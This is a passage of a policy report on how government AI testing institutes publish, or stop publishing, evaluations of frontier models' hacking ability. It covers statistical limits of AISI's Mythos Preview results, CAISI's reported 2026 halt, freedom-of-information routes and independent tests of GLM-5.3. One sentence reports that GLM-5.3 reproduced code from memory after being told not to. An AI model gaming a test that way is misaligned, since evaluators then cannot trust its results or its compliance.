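The two versions of Mythos Preview succeeded in nine attempts between them, three by one version and six by the other. If they were equally capable, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 37% of the time. These results therefore don't reliably show that the newer version was better at this task. They also don't show that it was equally good, because ten attempts per version can easily miss a real improvement.

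AISI would need around 40 attempts with each version to have a good chance of telling a 30% success rate from a 60% one. It put the cost of a 100-million-token attempt at about $85 for Opus 4.6. At that price, the 80 attempts would cost about $6,800, though Mythos Preview may cost more and long attempts also take time.

AISI has other evidence of improvement. The newer version completed a second network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier version had never completed it. If the earlier version also had ten attempts, a difference of 3 to 0 would still occur by chance about 21% of the time. The results on the two networks together make it more likely that the newer version is better, but the evidence is still modest.

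The number of steps completed could be more informative than the number of full successes, because an attempt that stops at step 31 and one that stops at step 2 both count as failures. The earlier version averaged 22 of 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. If AISI published the last step reached in every attempt for both versions, outsiders could compare the versions much more precisely.

The claim that Mythos Preview *can* complete the attack needs less evidence. One genuine success is enough, and a reader could check whether it was genuine from the transcript, without running the model.

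AISI has published a fair amount about the test:

- The attack has 32 steps on a network with four subnets and about 20 computers.
- It begins after the attacker has gained access to the network.
- AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.
- The network has no active defenders, and the model faces no penalty for setting off alarms.
- Each model can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

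AISI has also published a chart of average progress with the main milestones, and a paper that describes the network more fully. But the network remains private, and another team's 32-step network could be much easier or harder. Because AISI deliberately built a route to the goal into its network, a success shows that a model can attack small, weakly defended systems, as AISI concludes, but not whether it could attack well-defended ones.

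### When the test is public but the model is not

Even if AISI released the whole network, outsiders couldn't reproduce the 3 successes in 10 without the earlier version of Mythos Preview. A later version with the same name may have different capabilities.

ExploitBench has the same problem even though it is public. CAISI reported 57% for Mythos Preview and 41% for GPT-5.5, both with system-level safeguards switched off. As with CTF-Archive-Diamond, a lower score from the public version of GPT-5.5 wouldn't prove CAISI wrong. A result near 41% would be more informative, because safeguards can lower a model's score but are unlikely to raise it.

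Outsiders who doubted Anthropic's account of Mythos had to use less direct evidence. Sceptics argued that Anthropic was exaggerating and pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. Epoch AI then gathered the public evidence it could find on Mythos's hacking ability. Consistent results from several tests can make an official claim more credible, but they don't reproduce the score that an institute reported for one version of a model.

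A developer could help by keeping the tested version and letting approved researchers use it, or by running their tests on it in an enclave. It could also publish a hash of the weights so that later evaluators could confirm they had the same version. All of this requires the developer's consent, and without it outsiders have only whatever transcripts the institute publishes.

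## When an institute stops publishing

An institute that keeps its tasks private usually still announces a result, which outsiders can examine. In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that US officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models, which would have left outsiders with no results to examine. But CAISI had published three more assessments by the end of October. The halt was narrower than most accounts suggest, and the government does not seem to have published any document saying what it covered.

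### The American case by date

On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would let government scientists test new models for security flaws before release. Within a week the announcement had disappeared. According to *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026), Reuters checked the page on 11 May and found an error message. The link later led to CAISI's website. Neither the department nor the White House immediately responded to Reuters.

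On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capability of advanced models. They also set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers. This summary comes from Budd (2026), a letter by the Republican senator Ted Budd objecting to the halt.

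News of the halt came on 9 June. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of the Wall Street Journal story, attributes it to unnamed "people familiar with the matter". They said officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while the government implemented the order. They also said CAISI was still testing models internally, and that the White House had ordered the removal of the May announcement. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross's work but neither confirmed nor denied the instruction in the story.

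In a letter dated 26 June, which his office released on 30 June, Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". CAISI finished its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 8 July and released it on 17 July. This may have been a response to Budd, but the timing doesn't prove it. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint test of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, and updated it on 12 August.

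A day after that update, the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026) released a letter to the Commerce Secretary from Representative Ro Khanna, the committee's senior Democrat. Khanna complained that CAISI had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The administration's own AI Action Plan had asked CAISI to study this and "as appropriate, publish" its evaluations. He asked why CAISI had lost two directors in four months, why the May announcement had disappeared and why officials had blocked CAISI's reports. He set a deadline of 1 September for a reply, and none seems to be public.

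NIST's list of the center's publications also includes an assessment of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on 14 August. By 30 September, NIST had changed the title of its topic page on AI to *Super intelligence* (2017). Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* says that on 4 October the president announced a new group to coordinate federal work on the technology. The group reports directly to him and his chief of staff.

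On 8 November 2026, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an AP story published by ABC News, stated that the center "has stopped publishing its research". Two former officials told AP anonymously that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story doesn't identify the office, so it could be the new group or another one.

### What stopped and what continued

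AP's statement is too broad. The center kept publishing assessments after June and has since issued guidance on handling incidents during training and testing. Its most recent publication is a draft on measuring uplift, which NIST released on 24 November.

| Output | Since 9 June 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments of Chinese open-weight models | GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 | Official pages |
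| Results on censorship and propaganda | None in the key findings on GLM-5.2, and the Kimi K3 test covered only cyber | Official pages and Khanna's letter |
| Assessments devoted to an American model | None listed | Official list |
| Guidance | Incident response and the draft on uplift | Official pages |
| Internal testing | Reportedly continued, at least until July | Anonymous sources |
| The instruction to stop | No published text | Anonymous sources |

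The many references to the halt confirm it less than they seem to. Budd cites the Wall Street Journal for it, and Khanna cites the same story and an article on the AI news site Transformer. Their letters show that members of both parties took the report seriously but don't provide a second source.

Outsiders also can't easily tell how the halt affected reports on American models. The last assessments devoted to these models on NIST's list appear to be two joint tests with the UK from late 2024. Since then, CAISI has published American models' scores mostly for comparison in reports on Chinese models, and it continued to do so in July. A ban on reports about American models might therefore have changed nothing the public could see.

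Officials may have exempted Chinese models from the start, approved each release separately or quietly lifted the halt. The first two would make the published results a selected sample, which can mislead even when every report is accurate. Suppose Chinese models really trail by six months, and CAISI's estimates vary around that figure in a bell curve with a standard deviation of two months. If officials released only the estimates above six months, the published average would be

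$$6+2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\approx 7.6 \text{ months}.$$

The published record doesn't look like CAISI is choosing what to release in order to advertise an American lead. It put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind before the halt and GLM-5.2 six months behind after it, and both later reports on Z.ai's models contain findings that an administration with that aim might have preferred to leave out. But nobody outside the government knows which assessments CAISI finished and did not publish.

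The censorship results may instead be missing because CAISI changed its priorities before anyone told it to stop publishing. NIST named censorship as a risk in its September 2025 DeepSeek announcement, but CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro, published more than a month before the reported halt, concentrated on capability and cost.

### The unpublished framework and the case for secrecy

The June order also called for a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the order asks companies to share previews of powerful models before release. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that officials met the 1 August deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. On 10 September CBS News found that the White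 House had still not released the framework.

There is a serious argument for keeping some of this secret. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that the tests mainly give the government early knowledge of what is coming. That could help with both cyberattack and defence, which governments normally keep private. For example, a test might show that an unreleased model can find flaws in software that hospitals use. Attackers could then learn where to look from even a short public summary, before anyone had fixed the flaws. A foreign intelligence service might also learn from a result which company's model is most worth stealing. Budd, who wanted CAISI to publish, agreed that the NSA's expertise was critical and that theft by adversaries was a real risk.

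The columnist also doubts that the government has much to hide yet, because the science of testing is young and most of the expertise is in private companies. That may be true, but it weakens the case for a secret framework, because outside criticism would be especially useful if the methods are immature.

Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* accepts that officials should withhold details that would help an attacker, but sees no reason to hide the criteria or the definition of a covered model. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether a model was approved or refused because of its test results or for political reasons. The article cites the export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models as a case that might raise this question. Security concerns also do little to explain why censorship results are missing, since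 knowing that a Chinese chatbot avoids certain subjects doesn't help anyone attack a network.

Secrecy can also affect competition. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups wanted the White House to publish the framework, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A large company that has read the criteria can prepare a model to meet them, which gives it an advantage over smaller rivals that have to guess what the criteria are.

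Other objections concerned CAISI itself. Budd argued that open findings help other researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models. OpenAI told officials that CAISI's role was important and called publicly for giving it more resources, according to Hindustan Times. OpenAI already worked with CAISI, and its support for government testing there doesn't necessarily mean it wants its own results published. David Sacks, an investor and White House adviser, warned instead that overzealous testing by any agency could slow the release of new models.

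ABC News also reported the more favourable view that closeness to the White House might bring the center more prominence and money. But critics feared that officials would alter or mute findings to please the industry. Outsiders could not easily detect either kind of interference, because when someone softens a report before its release, there is no public original to compare it with.

### The British institute over the same months

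UK AISI published steadily during this period. In June it released its RealityTest dataset and its Engineering Playbook. In July it reported on the hacking ability of leading open-weight models, including GLM-5.2, and published the Network's first guidance for evaluators. Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, reported on further technical guidance from the institute in October.

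Very little in law guarantees that UK AISI will keep publishing. It has no statute of its own, so a minister could stop its reports, much as American officials reportedly did. Ministers narrowed the subjects it covers when they renamed it in 2025. A developer unhappy with its reports could also stop sharing models.

UK AISI's protection comes from money, connections and habit. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. Transformer puts CAISI's budget at about $15 million by including half of a two-year loan, while AP counts only its regular $10 million. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the interim director appointed in September 2025 came from the intelligence agency GCHQ. These links give UK AISI influence, but they would also make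 it easy for officials to quietly ask it to delay publication.

Regular publication may be a better safeguard. UK AISI has reported cyber results for one leading model after another, so readers would notice if it tested the next one and published nothing. CAISI publishes fewer assessments and at irregular intervals, so it is hard to tell a halt from an ordinary gap.

### Archived pages and official records

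An outsider looking for a deleted page can start with the Internet Archive, which keeps dated copies of websites. This works well for a short announcement such as the one from 5 May, if the archive copied it in the days before it disappeared. Readers can also use archived copies to see what an institute changed. NIST updated its page on Kimi K3 twenty days after its release, for example, and a copy from July would let readers compare the two versions. Copies made before late September also preserve the older names, which NIST has since replaced on pages such as its 2017 AI topic page. But an archive cannot recover an assessment that CAISI never put online, and it may have copied a web page without the linked report or data files.

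People can request unpublished records under freedom-of-information law. In the United States, documents related to a test are probably easier to get than the test itself. A requester could ask NIST for the instruction to stop publishing, or for the testing agreements with Google, xAI and Microsoft. Agencies may withhold internal advice that comes before a decision, but this exemption generally doesn't protect the final decision. NIST might black out the companies' commercial terms in the agreements.

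Test results are harder to obtain. An agency can refuse to release properly classified records or confidential business information it received from a company. Another law lets it withhold commercially sensitive results for up to five years if it produced them under a cooperative research agreement. CAISI has this kind of agreement with OpenMined, but it isn't clear whether its agreements with model developers also qualify. The agency must still release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt material, so a requester might get the date of a test and the name of the model without the score.

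The June order makes this route less useful. A 1959 law lets the NSA refuse requests for information about its activities, even unclassified information. Freedom-of-information law also doesn't cover the president's immediate staff, so if the center's staff report informally to them, outsiders may have to rely on NIST having kept its own copies. Agencies normally have 20 working days to answer a request, but many take far longer, and a requester who disagrees with a refusal may have to sue.

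British law also sets a limit of 20 working days for answering requests. Departments may refuse on grounds of national security or commercial interests, but they usually have to weigh the refusal against the public interest. Information from GCHQ or other security bodies is exempt outright. Another exemption covers continuing research that a department intends to publish, and it could apply to an unfinished evaluation.

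No well-known request seems to have obtained withheld test results from either institute, so it is uncertain how officials would apply these rules to an AI evaluation. A first request for ordinary administrative records is more promising. For example, FedScoop reported in *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* that NIST had not publicly shared records of its AI consortium's meetings or accomplishments, although the group grew to about 280 members. The government probably can't classify most of those records, though some may contain members' business information.

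Members of Congress can ask for things that an ordinary requester would not get, including classified briefings. But Budd wrote as a single senator, and Khanna is in the minority on his committee, so neither could force a reply on his own. A committee chair can call officials to a hearing and, in many cases, issue a subpoena. The letters still put specific questions on the public record, and constituents can ask the members what reply they received.

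### Developers' accounts of government tests

Developers publish system cards, which describe a new model and its safety tests and sometimes quote findings from government institutes. According to Transformer, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found but none that CAISI found.

CAISI may still have tested these models. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the company took it offline. CAISI may have found no vulnerabilities, or it may have found some and reported them privately or asked Anthropic not to quote them. Anthropic may also have left them out. Readers can't tell from a system card which of these happened.

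When a developer does quote an institute, the institute has already reduced its test runs to findings, and the developer chooses which findings to mention and how to word them. Suppose an institute finds five ways around a model's safeguards and the developer fixes three. The developer could truthfully write that the institute "found vulnerabilities, which helped us strengthen our safeguards". Readers would not learn that two of the five still worked, or whether the institute had checked the fixes.

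System cards still have some value as evidence. A developer that misquotes an institute risks a public correction, and it has little reason to invent a weakness in its own product. An admission of a serious flaw is therefore more credible than a claim that testers were satisfied. But the risk of correction disappears if the institute is not allowed to publish, and outsiders then depend on the developer's account. For example, CBS News had to rely on OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for an account of the government's review of GPT-6 Astra.

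### Tests by independent bodies

Outsiders can also look for other organisations' tests of the same model. At least four organisations tested GLM-5.3's hacking ability. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* gives results from NIST, Anthropic and the security company Irregular. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own assessment on 30 October, according to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

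| Tester | What it tested | GLM-5.3's result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, at NIST | Hacking ability | Best open-weight model so far | About four months behind leading US systems |
| Irregular | 13 attacks with several stages | 3 completed at least once | GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate test |
| Anthropic | Attacks on software flaws | Worked in 12% of attempts | Mythos: 14% |
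| Japan's institute | Developing attack code | More than twice its predecessor's ability | Predecessor |

These results support the claim that GLM-5.3 was unusually good at hacking for an open-weight model, but they don't confirm the four-month lag. GLM-5.3 looks nearly level with Mythos in Anthropic's test and far behind Astra in Irregular's, though Irregular didn't give the two models identical scenarios. Irregular also counts an attack as completed if the model succeeded at least once, so the result depends on how many attempts it allowed. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and restricts access to Mythos, which gives it an interest in showing that freely available models are dangerous.

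In separate tests, Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reached correct answers by reproducing code from memory after being told not to.

All four could test GLM-5.3 because anyone can download it. Outsiders have much less access to closed models. Independent testing therefore works best for the Chinese open-weight models that CAISI still publishes on, and is a poor replacement for unpublished assessments of unreleased American models.

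### Proposals to put the center's role into law

Two proposals in Congress would give the American center a firmer legal basis. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write its current role into law, raise its funding to $20 million and order a study of moving it out of NIST. The House Science Committee took up the bill in the last week of June. According to Transformer, some members wanted more money, but procedural rules kept them from going above $20 million.

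The Great American AI Act is a larger proposal by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Their draft would authorise $100 million for the center, move it out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and put it in charge of licensing independent auditors for AI models. Obernolte and Trahan had not introduced the bill as of July, and most Democrats objected to how far it would override state AI laws. The two representatives have tried to advance parts of it separately. Neither proposal seems to have become law by late November.

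A permanent legal role would make it harder for a president to abolish the center or quietly transfer its work. It would not necessarily make the center publish anything, and Transformer's account of the proposals mentions no such duty. If the law required the center to publish "as appropriate", the wording in the AI Action Plan, officials could still decide that no report was appropriate. A stronger law could require the center to list every completed assessment by a fixed date and give a written reason for each one it withheld. Outsiders still couldn't check the withheld results, but they would know the assessments existed.
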